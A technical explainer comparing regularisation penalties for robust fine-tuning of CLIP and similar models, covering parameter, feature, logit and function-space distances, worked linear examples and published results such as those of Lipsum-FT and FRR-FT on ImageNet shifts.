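CLIP scores an image against whatever texts the user supplies, so a penalty on its logits requires choosing texts as well as images.

CAR-FT (context-aware robust fine-tuning), from Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues, uses a fixed set of texts that describe an image's context, such as whether it is a photograph or a sketch. Replacing the class captions with these texts makes CLIP's zero-shot classifier predict context instead of class. The penalty is the KL divergence between the reference model's and the fine-tuned model's context predictions on the fine-tuning images. The model can thus learn new labels for photographs, but it is penalised if it stops recognising them as photographs.

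Lipsum-FT replaces the context texts with random strings of tokens from CLIP's vocabulary, which are nearly always nonsense. For M such strings t₁ to t_M, and with g and h again standing for CLIP's image and text encoders, the penalty is

R(θ) = (1/2M) Σₘ (h(tₘ) · g_θ(x) − h(tₘ) · g_θ₀(x))²

Writing Δ for the change in the image vector, g_θ(x) − g_θ₀(x), turns this into

R(θ) = ½ ΔᵀCΔ, with C = (1/M) Σₘ h(tₘ)h(tₘ)ᵀ

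Logit distance is a weighted feature distance. If C were the identity matrix, it would be ordinary last-layer feature distance. The weighting by C makes the distance larger for feature changes that alter the image's match with text more, and zero for changes orthogonal to every text vector.

Nam and colleagues compared these penalties on CLIP ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The third column averages V2, R, A and Sketch.

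| Model | ImageNet (%) | Four shifted datasets (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 68.2 | 59.3 | 52.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 | 39.7 |
| CAR-FT | 83.2 | 59.4 | 43.7 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 62.7 | 49.9 |

All four fine-tuned models learned ImageNet about equally well, so the comparison is fair. Lipsum-FT recovered most of the loss on ImageNet-A. Its average is higher than the reference model's because fine-tuning improved accuracy on V2 and Sketch.

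CAR-FT uses a list of contexts as its texts and a KL divergence as its penalty, while Lipsum-FT uses random texts and a squared difference. Nam and colleagues tested each change separately on DomainNet, evaluating the results on infographics. CAR-FT scored 43.3%. Switching to a squared difference raised the score to 44.5%, switching to random texts raised it to 45.8%, and making both changes, which gives Lipsum-FT, raised it to 46.0%. The texts therefore mattered more than the formula, presumably because random texts measure the image vector along many directions and a list of contexts covers only a few.

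In CaRot, another method for CLIP, the model to be matched changes during training. The teacher starts as the reference model and then follows the model in training at a distance:

ψ ← αψ + (1 − α)θ

where ψ are the teacher's weights and α is slightly below 1. CaRot penalises differences between the two models' probabilities for which image in a batch goes with which text. If θ moves at a steady pace and the teacher updates at every step, the teacher ends up about α/(1 − α) steps behind, or 99 steps when α = 0.99. A slow drift then costs little however far it goes. The penalty restrains sudden changes more than it holds the model near its starting point, and so it isn't strictly a distance from the reference model at all.

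Proxy-FDA returns to features, but matches neighbourhoods of features instead of individual ones. It finds each image's nearest neighbours among the reference model's features and trains the new model to keep similar neighbourhoods. It also adds artificial feature vectors ("proxies") because a training batch contains a limited number of images. The reasoning is that matching features one by one can be too strict, because a whole group may move together without losing the information in its arrangement.

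### Features that move while answers stay the same

The linear model of Kumar and colleagues shows how far features can move without any effect. Its output is vᵀBx. Rotate the features by any rotation matrix U, and rotate the head to match, and the output becomes

(Uv)ᵀ(UB)x = vᵀUᵀUBx = vᵀBx

because UᵀU is the identity. A half-turn can move a feature vector by twice its own length with no change in any answer. Kumar and colleagues allow for this in their theory, where the distance between two feature extractors is the smallest value of ‖B − UB′‖ over all rotations U. LDIFS makes no such allowance. Nor is the freedom limited to rotations. As Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out, a language model's hidden layer can undergo any invertible linear change, and if the next step undoes it, every output probability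 stays the same.

This may matter less in practice than it seems. A rotation with a matching correction is a symmetry, like the rescalings in the previous section, so it does little to reduce the training loss, and a penalty that prevents it does little harm.

A change in features is more serious when the next layer does not compensate for it. Suppose CLIP's image vector is (1, 0) for every cat and (0, 1) for every dog, and the caption vectors for "cat" and "dog" are the same two vectors. If fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates of every image vector but leaves the captions unchanged, the distances between images stay the same, yet CLIP classifies every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat. A penalty on changes in the distances between image features would be zero. A linear probe trained on the new features would also fail to reveal the error, because it would learn the swapped positions and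 score 100%.

The experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues show a milder version of this, because they also recorded zero-shot accuracy, which is measured with fixed captions. After plain fine-tuning on EuroSAT, average accuracy on the eight other tasks (leaving out ImageNet) fell by 5.7 points with the probe and 14.9 points zero-shot. On aerial scenes, the drops were 2.2 and 28.4 points. The features still separated the classes but no longer lined up as well with the captions. Mukhoti and colleagues prefer the probe because it measures what information the image encoder retains, but the drop in zero-shot accuracy is what matters to anyone who uses CLIP through its captions.

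LDIFS mostly closed the gap when the model was fine-tuned on EuroSAT, and zero-shot accuracy on the other tasks rose by 2.1 points. It did not close the gap when the model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on aerial scenes fell by 0.4 points for the probe and 6.9 points for the zero-shot classifier.

Language models can also stop giving answers that they still tell apart. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, taught three small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then to classify news by topic. They split the loss on the old task into two parts:

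−log p(y | x) = −log p(y | x, answer in S) − log p(S | x)

S is the set of old answers. The first part on the right measures confusion among them, and the second measures how much probability has moved to other words. This leakage grew in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In three runs with Pythia-410M, accuracy over the whole vocabulary dropped to zero, although the models still ranked the right sentiment above the wrong one for 63%, 78% and 81% of the reviews. Ruscio and colleagues split output probabilities here rather than training probes on features, but their results support much the same warning, that a test offering only the old answers can miss most of the damage.

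### Small moves in sensitive directions

Feature distance can also fail in the opposite way, because a small change in the features can change the answer. Suppose a photograph's CLIP features are almost equally close to those of the captions "lemon" and "lime". If the scale s is 100, a change of 0.02 in the difference between the two cosines changes the odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A much larger move at right angles to both caption features can leave the odds unchanged.

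Logits are closer to the output than features are, but distances between them have the same problem. Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 2, 1.9 and −5. Raising the last one by 3 leaves its probability below 1% and the answer unchanged. Raising the middle one by 0.2 changes the answer, although the squared distance is 225 times smaller. Adding 3 to all three logits gives an even larger distance than raising only the last one, but doesn't change the probabilities. A squared difference such as Lipsum-FT's penalises that last kind of change, which a KL penalty such as CAR-FT's ignores. The squared version still did slightly better on infographics, so examples like these are not enough to tell which penalty trains the better model.

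Picozzi corrects for sensitivity by weighting each direction according to its effect on the output. For a small change δ in the activations at some layer,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

J measures how the model's final hidden state responds to a change at that layer, and H measures how the next-token probabilities respond to a change in the final hidden state. This is the same approximation as the Fisher-weighted parameter distance, with activations in place of weights. Picozzi tested it by making small changes to activations at three depths in 11 language models. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of the actual change in output to the predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

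Picozzi also switched off individual features in Pythia-410M and measured the effect on its predictions. Over 303 such changes, the sensitivity-weighted distance had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the effect. The size of the feature's activation alone had a lower but still strong correlation of 0.896. In that model at least, large changes in features usually went with large changes in output, even though the counterexamples show that this need not happen.

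These tests altered the activations at one layer without changing the rest of the network. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers, so J and H no longer describe the model by the end of training. For instance, if a later layer compensated for a rotation, G would predict a large change in output where there was none. Some evidence suggests that the idea also helps during training. In a 70-million-parameter language model, Picozzi compared updates that take output sensitivity into account with a tuned AdamW that had an explicit KL penalty. Over a range of equal gains on the target task, AdamW caused 1.57 times as much change in the behaviour that training was meant to preserve.

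### A case where features tracked OOD success

The best argument for monitoring features comes from robotics. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied π₀, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At intervals during fine-tuning, they took the features at layer 10 of 18 and tested how often a small trained projection could match them to a separate text encoder's representation of the right instruction. Accuracy was 62.74% before fine-tuning, then fell sharply, partly recovered and fell again.

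Success on altered versions of the robot's tasks rose and fell much as the feature score did, with a rank correlation of 0.943 over six checkpoints. Success on the original tasks rose almost throughout training, so the feature score was not simply a measure of how long training had lasted. However, six checkpoints are few, and all come from one training run. The two rankings differ by a single swap of adjacent checkpoints, and one more swap would have lowered the correlation to 0.886.

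Xu and colleagues then trained π₀ with an added loss that pulls its features towards the instruction's representation. The average success rate rose from 36.1% to 43.8% on a simulated benchmark, and OOD success rose by up to 21.5 points on a real two-armed robot. This is evidence about prevention as well as prediction, but it concerns a different kind of closeness from the one LDIFS enforces. LDIFS keeps a model's features close to its own earlier features, whereas this loss uses a trained projection to compare π₀'s features with another encoder's representation of the task. If all of π₀'s features rotated together, the projection could rotate with them and leave the score unchanged, but LDIFS would count the rotation as a large departure from the reference model.

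## Distance between functions, and why the choice of inputs decides what it measures

A function distance compares only the outputs of the reference model and the fine-tuned model on the same inputs, so it is zero for any rescaling of weights or rotation of features that leaves every output unchanged. The distance depends on which inputs are chosen, because two models that behave identically on one set can differ greatly on another.

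### Definition

Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, give a general definition. Let P be a distribution of inputs and let ρ measure how far apart two outputs are. The function distance is then

D_P(θ, θ₀) = E_{x∼P} [ρ(f_θ(x), f_θ₀(x))]

For models that predict numbers, they suggest a squared difference for ρ, and for classifiers a KL divergence. In practice the average over P has to come from a sample of N inputs:

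D_P(θ, θ₀) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ρ(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θ₀(xᵢ))

The inputs need no labels, because the reference model's outputs take the place of correct answers.

P is part of the definition of function distance, so two models have no single function distance. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes the distance between two functions geometrically, as a weighted sum of their squared differences at individual inputs, where the weights amount to an input distribution. Someone who cares only about a classifier's outputs on natural images can give all other inputs a weight of zero. *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025) bases its distance on how often two classifiers put an input in different classes. It compares three networks using inputs from a truncated normal distribution and then using uniform inputs, so each pair of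 networks has two distances even though their parameters stay the same.

### What a few hundred inputs can establish

Benjamin and colleagues could usually estimate the distance between two functions to within a few percent using a few hundred images, even though the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. Estimating the distance between successive epochs took nearly 1,000 images, and estimating the distance from the starting point took more images early in training than later.

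These numbers are small because the error of an average depends on how much the individual differences vary, not on the number of weights or possible inputs. If the differences have standard deviation σ, the standard error of their average over N images is σ/√N. For instance, if σ is half the mean, 400 images give a standard error of 2.5% of the mean.

This covers only the error from sampling P. Suppose that one image in 1,000 under P is a sketch and the rest are photographs, and that two models agree on every photograph but disagree completely on sketches (ρ = 1). The true distance is 0.001. A sample of 300 images contains no sketches 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), and the estimate is then zero. That is within 0.001 of the true average over P, but it doesn't show that the models disagree on sketches.

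A small distance under P does limit the distance under another distribution Q if P covers the same inputs. If no input is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then

D_Q ≤ M · D_P

If sketches make up a thousandth of P, M is 1,000, so a distance of 0.001 under P allows a distance of up to 1 on sketches. If P contains no sketches, no finite M exists, and the distance under P doesn't limit the distance on sketches.

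Two models can have zero distance on the fine-tuning inputs and still differ on other inputs. Suppose every lemon in the fine-tuning photographs is yellow and oval, and every lime is green and round. Let c be +1 for yellow and −1 for green, and let s be +1 for oval and −1 for round. The reference model outputs c and the fine-tuned model outputs s. In the photographs c always equals s, so the distance between the models is zero however many photographs are sampled. Among toys and drawings in which colour and shape vary independently, the models disagree half the time. Each disagreement has a squared difference of 4, so the average is 2. Penalizing the distance on the photographs could not have prevented this disagreement, because the penalty would be zero.

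### Estimating the distance without keeping the inputs

Unlike L2-SP, a function penalty requires a store of inputs. This needn't take much memory. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that for a small digit classifier, EWC has to store 1,148,820 extra numbers, as many as there are pixels in 1,465 images, while their own penalty used 1,024 images. Sometimes, however, the old data are private or no longer available.

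Dhawan and colleagues designed an approximation for networks with relu units that stores only summary statistics: the mean and covariance of the inputs, and how often each unit is active. It treats units as switching on and off at random at those rates, then follows the difference between the two models from layer to layer:

Δs = ΔW · a₀ + W₁ · Δa + Δb

Here a₀ is the layer's input in the old model, Δa is the change in that input from the old model to the new one, ΔW and Δb are the changes in the layer's weights and biases, and W₁ is its new weight matrix. Multiplying Δs by 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones gives the next layer's Δa.

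The two-weight network a · relu(bx) shows the advantage of the layer-by-layer formula over a quadratic approximation such as EWC's. For the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the Fisher matrix predicted a large divergence although the function had not changed. For a positive x, the layer-by-layer formula gives 9x + 10 · (−0.9x) = 0, which is correct. This is because it includes the product of the changes in the two layers, which a quadratic approximation in the weights captures poorly when the weights move far.

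On sequences of digit and CIFAR-100 tasks, this method preserved earlier tasks better than other approximations that store no examples, and about as well as the best methods that do. But its statistics describe only one set of old inputs, so it can't detect changes on other inputs.

### Four ways to compare two outputs

The measure ρ also matters. Let p be the reference model's probabilities for an input and q the fine-tuned model's. Four common choices are

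- squared difference: Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²
- total variation: ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|
- forward KL, or KL(reference, fine-tuned): Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)
- reverse KL, or KL(fine-tuned, reference): Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Suppose the reference model and two fine-tuned versions of it give these probabilities for one drawing:

| | Lemon | Orange | Tennis ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
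| Model B | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Model A gives the orange a probability close to zero. Model B gives the tennis ball ten times the probability that the reference does. Their distances from the reference, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Further from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.0128 | 0.0122 | A |
| Total variation | 0.080 | 0.090 | B |
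| Forward KL | 0.121 | 0.091 | A |
| Reverse KL | 0.061 | 0.159 | B |

By two of the four measures, A changed more, and by the other two, B did. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved, which is 8 percentage points for A and 9 for B. Squaring gives more weight to large individual changes, so it ranks A higher, because A has two changes of 0.08 while B has one of 0.09 and two smaller ones. A count of changed answers would be zero for both, since all three models answer "lemon".

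The two KL divergences differ by much more. Forward KL is high when the fine-tuned model gives little probability to an answer that had appreciable probability under the reference model, like A's orange, which contributes 0.09 · log 9 ≈ 0.20. Reverse KL is high when the fine-tuned model favours an answer that was very unlikely under the reference model, like B's tennis ball, which contributes 0.10 · log 10 ≈ 0.23. So a forward KL penalty discourages dropping old answers, and a reverse KL penalty discourages adding new ones. For very small changes the two have the same quadratic approximation, so the choice only matters once the outputs have moved noticeably.

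A small KL divergence in either direction guarantees a small total variation, which can't exceed √(KL/2). A small total variation doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, because forward KL is infinite if the fine-tuned model gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability under the reference model, however small.

For language models, the direction of the KL divergence also affects which inputs the models are compared on. The divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is a sum of per-token divergences, each measured given the text so far. The reference model generates that text for forward KL, and the fine-tuned model generates it for reverse KL. If fine-tuning leads a model to start its responses in a new way, reverse KL compares how the two models would continue those new openings, while forward KL mostly compares how they would continue the old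 ones.

### A logit penalty is already a function penalty

Yuan and colleagues sort the penalties for CLIP by type. They classify CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT as "logits alignment" and their own penalty as "functional alignment", and they describe changes in parameters, features and logits as imperfect proxies for changes in the function. Their functional penalty is

(1/N) Σᵢ |f_θ(x̃ᵢ) − f_θ₀(x̃ᵢ)|²

where x̃ᵢ is an altered copy of the fine-tuning image xᵢ. The alterations stand in for OOD images.

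If f returns logits, this formula is a squared logit distance. The logits for a fixed set of texts are outputs of the model, so averaging their differences over images gives a function distance under the general definition. CAR-FT's penalty is also a function distance, for a classifier whose classes are contexts such as "photograph" and "sketch". A penalty on CLIP's final image vectors is a function distance if the function is the image encoder, which may be the relevant function for someone who plans to use the encoder with captions not yet written.

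Lipsum-FT and the functional penalty therefore use the same kind of distance but compute it on different inputs. Lipsum-FT uses the original images and random texts, while the functional penalty uses altered images and class names. The two may also differ in output scale, since f could return probabilities instead of logits.

The output scale has an effect of its own. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the logits for an image by a small vector δ. Then

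KL ≈ ½ Var_p(δ)

where the variance is across classes, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. With two classes this is ½p(1 − p)g², where g is the change in the gap between the two logits. The same g counts about 25 times as much for an image on which the reference model is split 50–50 as for one on which it is 99% sure. A squared logit distance treats the two images equally. Switching from logits to probabilities thus works rather like changing the input distribution, because it shifts the emphasis towards images on which the reference model is undecided.

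Yuan and colleagues justify working in function space by arguing that robustness depends on how a model's output responds as the input varies. This is a good reason to measure distance on varied inputs, but it supports a logit penalty on those inputs equally well. The experiment behind the "poor proxy" claim doesn't show that function distance is better than logit distance either, because Benjamin and colleagues compared function distance with distance between weights. To show that function distance has an advantage beyond the choice of inputs, an experiment would have to use the same images and texts for the function penalty and the logit penalty.

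### A linear model where the inputs decide

The effect of the inputs can be worked out exactly for a linear model, f(x) = w · x. If the weights move by Δ = w − w₀, the output for x moves by Δ · x, and the average squared change is

E[(Δ · x)²] = ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, assuming that they average zero. If Σ is the identity matrix, so that inputs vary equally and independently in every direction, this is simply ‖Δ‖². Parameter distance is then exactly a function distance, and L2-SP is a function penalty on imaginary inputs of this kind. Whether it works better than a penalty on real inputs depends on which of the two look more like the OOD inputs.

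Take two weights and uncorrelated inputs. Let sᵢ be the variance of input i in the fine-tuning data, w*ᵢ the best weight for the new task, and mᵢ the price of changing weight i. Minimising

Σᵢ sᵢ(wᵢ − w*ᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ mᵢ(wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ)²

gives

wᵢ = (sᵢw*ᵢ + λmᵢw₀,ᵢ) / (sᵢ + λmᵢ)

A parameter penalty sets every mᵢ to 1. A function penalty on ID inputs sets mᵢ to the ID variance sᵢ, and one on OOD inputs sets it to the OOD variance.

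Let the reference weights be (1, 1), the task optimum (2, 3) and λ = 1. The ID variances are 1 and 0.01, so the fine-tuning data hardly vary in the second direction. The OOD variances are both 1. In the table, task error is the average squared error on ID inputs minus its lowest possible value.

| Penalty | Weights | Task error | Squared OOD distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 0 | 5 |
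| Function distance on ID inputs | (1.5, 2) | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| Parameter distance | (1.5, 1.02) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The parameter penalty preserves the outputs on OOD inputs five times better than the ID function penalty. Moving the second weight to its new optimum would barely improve the task, and the ID function penalty for the move is equally small, so the weight ends up halfway between its old value and the new optimum. This changes the outputs on OOD inputs a lot. The parameter penalty applies to the move in full, so the weight barely changes.

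Its task error is slightly higher, so the comparison is not quite fair. Raising the function penalty's λ to about 1.12 makes the two task errors equal, but the OOD distances are still 1.12 and 0.25.

A different OOD distribution changes the outcome. Suppose the optimum is (2, 2) and both ID variances are 1, but the OOD variances are 1 and 25, so the OOD inputs vary much more in the second direction.

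| Penalty | Weights | Task error | Squared OOD distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 0 | 26 |
| Parameter distance | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 | 6.5 |
| Function distance on OOD inputs | (1.5, 1.04) | 1.17 | 0.29 |

The parameter penalty penalizes changes in the two weights equally, although a change in the second matters 25 times as much on OOD inputs. A function penalty on ID inputs would give the same result, because the ID covariance is the identity here. The OOD function penalty keeps the second weight almost unchanged but fits the task much worse. This worse fit explains only part of its advantage in OOD distance. Raising λ to about 3.3 for the parameter penalty brings its task error to the same 1.17, but lowers its OOD distance only to 1.42.

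In the first example, the parameter penalty did well only because the OOD inputs varied equally in both directions. Neither function distance nor parameter distance is better in general, even in a model this simple.

### Closed-form solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues solve a larger linear model meant to resemble CLIP. A matrix W turns each image into a vector, and fine-tuning changes W but leaves the text encoder alone. The columns of X are the fine-tuning images, and the columns of Y are targets that pull each image's vector towards its own caption and away from the others. Plain fine-tuning minimises ½‖WX − Y‖². (This differs from a linear version of CLIP's contrastive loss by a quadratic term, without which the problem would have no minimum.)

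Let P be the projection onto the directions that the training images span, and let ⁺ mark the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix wherever it can and returns zero elsewhere. The weights that best fit the task within those directions are

W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺

Starting from the reference weights W₀, gradient descent ends at the following solutions.

- Plain fine-tuning: W = W₀(I − P) + W*
- L2-SP, with the added penalty (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖²: W = (YXᵀ + λW₀)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹
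- Self-distillation, with the added penalty (λ/2)‖WX − W₀X‖²: W = W₀(I − P) + (λW₀P + W*)/(1 + λ)

Self-distillation here means the penalty on changes in image vectors described in the first section. It amounts to a penalty on function distance, measured on in-distribution inputs. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues favour it over L2-SP, which they describe as an unstructured blend that affects all directions.

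Their own formula contradicts that description. Let u be any direction at right angles to all the training images, so that Xᵀu = 0. Then (XXᵀ + λI)u = λu, which means that (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹u = u/λ. Therefore

Wu = (YXᵀu + λW₀u)/λ = W₀u

L2-SP leaves the weights unchanged in unseen directions for every positive λ. The unchanged part, W₀(I − P), also appears in their appendix, but only to find the limit as λ goes to zero.

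Within the span of the data, L2-SP has a clear structure too. Let v be an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue s, which measures how much the training images vary in that direction. Then

L2-SP: Wv = (sW* + λW₀)v / (s + λ)

Self-distillation: Wv = (W* + λW₀)v / (1 + λ)

The next table shows how much of the old weights each method keeps at λ = 1.

| Variation in the training images, s | Plain fine-tuning | L2-SP | Self-distillation |
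|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L2-SP adopts the new task's weights in directions where the data vary a lot and stays close to the old weights elsewhere. Self-distillation keeps the same share of the old weights in every direction where the data vary at all, so it loses half of them even where the variation is tiny, and keeps them all only where there is none. This explains the first linear example, where the data varied only slightly in the second direction.

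The contrast may be weaker in practice. XXᵀ is a sum over images, so s grows with the size of the dataset, and λ has to grow with it to keep the same balance in L2-SP. Gradient descent also learns each direction at a rate proportional to s, so without a penalty, a direction with s = 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as one with s = 100. If training stops early, weakly represented directions stay close to the reference whatever the penalty.

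All three methods preserve unseen directions, but OOD outputs can still change. Suppose that only the first of two inputs varies in the fine-tuning data, and that fine-tuning moves its weight by 0.5. In the OOD data, both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If the second weight stays fixed, the squared OOD distance is 0.25. Moving the second weight by −0.4 cancels much of the change in output and reduces the squared distance to 0.09, with no effect on the task. A penalty on OOD inputs would produce this correction, while L2-SP and a penalty on ID inputs would leave the second weight unchanged.

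Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also tested the methods on small nonlinear models. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder on grey handwritten digits with captions, then fine-tuned the image encoder on coloured digits. The digits 0 to 4 were red and the digits 5 to 9 were blue, each with 95% probability. The new task depended on colour, and every method learned it. Accuracy on the grey digits, initially 96.8%, fell by 37.9 points with plain fine-tuning, 13.6 with L2-SP and 1.8 with self-distillation.

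The formulas alone don't predict this ranking, because L2-SP keeps more of the old weights than self-distillation in some directions and less in others. A likely reason is that the coloured digits have the same shapes as the grey ones, so a penalty on outputs for coloured digits covers most of what the model needs for grey digits. Clothes or faces would have been a harder test of whether an ID penalty protects OOD behaviour.

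Asadollahzadeh and colleagues propose TRACER, which replaces the fixed reference model in self-distillation with a running average of the model's states since the start of training. They prove that this removes the pull towards the old weights within the span of the data, so the model converges to W* there. Unseen directions also stay unchanged, so in the linear theory a long enough run ends at W₀(I − P) + W*, the same solution as fine-tuning with no penalty. But they point out that in a run of fixed length, the average lags behind the model and keeps pulling it back. TRACER improves CLIP's OOD accuracy, presumably because of that lag or the nonlinearity of real networks.

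### Priors over functions

Bayesian statistics gives another way to combine penalties on weights and outputs. A prior describes how plausible each model is before any data is observed, and the negative logarithm of the prior acts as a penalty in the loss. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, and L2-SP to one centred on the reference weights.

A prior over weights implies a prior over functions, but the most plausible weights need not give the most plausible function. Qiu and colleagues show that anyone can rewrite a model's formula so that any chosen setting of the weights becomes the most plausible one. To look for the most plausible function instead, they add a correction to the log prior:

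−½ log det E_{x∼P} [J(x)ᵀJ(x)]

J(x) contains the derivatives of the output for x with respect to each weight. The correction tends to change weights that have little effect on the outputs, and it too depends on an input distribution P.

The correction can also break down. In the two-weight network a · relu(bx), the matrix inside the determinant is the Fisher matrix given earlier, whose determinant is always zero, so the correction is infinite for all weights. Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem in larger networks, where some useless solutions have infinite plausibility. Their workable approximation tended to make the models' confidence more accurate, but ordinary training often got as many answers right.

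Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, avoid the determinant by penalising outputs directly on a chosen set of inputs x̂, which they call context points. Training maximises

log p(data | θ) − (τ_f/2) Σₖ f_k(x̂)ᵀK⁻¹f_k(x̂) − (τ_θ/2)‖θ‖²

Here f_k(x̂) is the vector of the model's k-th outputs on all the context points, and τ_f and τ_θ set the strengths of the two penalties. The matrix K is hhᵀ + I, where h contains the features that a fixed feature extractor computes for the context points.

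K makes the penalty depend on which inputs resemble each other. If two context points have identical features whose squared length is 3, K has 4 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere. Raising the output by 1 on both points gives a penalty of 2/7, or about 0.29, while raising it by 1 on one and lowering it by 1 on the other gives a penalty of 2. An ordinary sum of squares would be 2 in both cases. The penalty is therefore larger when the model starts to treat similar inputs differently than when its outputs on them change together.

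Using both penalties is useful because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The output penalty penalizes changes according to their effect on the model's outputs, but only at the context points. The weight penalty is cruder, but it also restrains changes that leave the outputs at those points unchanged.

This method's two penalties pull the logits f_k(x̂) and the parameters θ towards zero, so it doesn't preserve a reference model's behaviour. When all the logits are zero, every class is equally likely, and the purpose is to make the model's predictions uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Replacing f_k(x̂) with the difference between the fine-tuned and reference outputs, and θ with θ − θ₀, would turn the method into a functional alignment penalty combined with L2-SP.

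*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) uses a related prior to fine-tune pre-trained models. The prior favours models that are uncertain about context inputs taken from a larger collection in the same field. It is most useful when those inputs differ clearly from the training data.

Where the reference model did badly, as CLIP did on photographs from new wildlife cameras, aiming for uncertainty is probably better than preserving the old answers. On ImageNet-R, aiming for uncertainty would lose much of what CLIP already got right.

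## A functional alignment penalty tested on CLIP

Yuan and colleagues built functional regularization robust fine-tuning (FRR-FT) on the argument for function distance. The method uses altered copies of the fine-tuning images in place of OOD images. Their experiments are the most direct evidence offered that a functional alignment penalty works better on CLIP than penalties on weights, features or logits.

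### Two penalties on altered images

Each training step starts with a batch of labelled images. RandAugment, a standard tool for varying training images, makes a copy x̃ᵢ of each image xᵢ and applies a few randomly chosen operations to it, such as rotation, shearing or a change of contrast. The fine-tuned model processes both versions, and the reference model processes only the copy. The functional alignment penalty, quoted in the previous section, compares the two models on the copies:

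R_align = (1/N) Σᵢ |f_θ(x̃ᵢ) − f_θ₀(x̃ᵢ)|²

FRR-FT adds a consistency penalty, which compares the fine-tuned model's output on each image with its own output on the copy:

R_cons = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θ(x̃ᵢ))

This is high when the model gives an answer appreciable probability on the original but very little on the copy. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ₁ · R_align + λ₂ · R_cons

where L_task is the usual classification loss on the unaltered images.

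The reference model plays no part in the consistency penalty, which can even work against alignment. Suppose the fine-tuned model has learned from the label to give "lemon" a probability of 1 on some photograph, while the reference model gives it only 0.2 on the altered copy. Let a be the fine-tuned model's probability for "lemon" on the copy. If both penalties were squared differences, a would minimise λ₁(a − 0.2)² + λ₂(a − 1)², which gives

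a = (0.2λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

or 0.6 when the two weights are equal. Alignment pulls the copy towards the old answer, and consistency pulls it towards the new one. FRR-FT as a whole is therefore not a pure penalty on distance from the reference model.

Yuan and colleagues do not say whether the aligned outputs are logits or probabilities. Their use of f in both formulas suggests probabilities, since a KL divergence needs them, but they also use f for CLIP's encoders. The choice matters because the squared distance between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, while the distance between logits has no upper limit. They also don't report λ₁, λ₂ or the strength of the RandAugment operations, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly from the paper.

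### Results on ImageNet

The tests covered three CLIP models with vision transformers, the largest being ViT-L/14, and one with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Each was trained on ImageNet for ten epochs with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The OOD averages below come from the published scores on the individual datasets. The last column leaves out ImageNet-V2, the dataset that most resembles the training data.

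| Backbone | Model | ImageNet (%) | V2, R, A and Sketch (%) | R, A and Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Reference | 75.55 | 72.02 | 72.74 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 85.26 | 67.44 | 64.33 |
| | FRR-FT | 86.77 | 74.25 | 72.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | Reference | 68.33 | 59.44 | 58.62 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 81.27 | 54.60 | 49.26 |
| | FRR-FT | 83.28 | 63.04 | 59.48 |
| ViT-B/32 | Reference | 63.34 | 49.79 | 47.73 |
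| | Plain fine-tuning | 76.17 | 45.39 | 39.02 |
| | FRR-FT | 78.98 | 52.17 | 47.02 |
| ResNet-50 | Reference | 59.84 | 43.06 | 39.79 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 76.23 | 41.59 | 33.94 |
| | FRR-FT | 76.92 | 46.79 | 40.23 |

On all four backbones, FRR-FT beat plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and beat the reference model on the four-dataset OOD average. No other method in the comparison did both on every backbone, though LDIFS, the feature penalty, also beat the reference model's OOD average on the three vision transformers.

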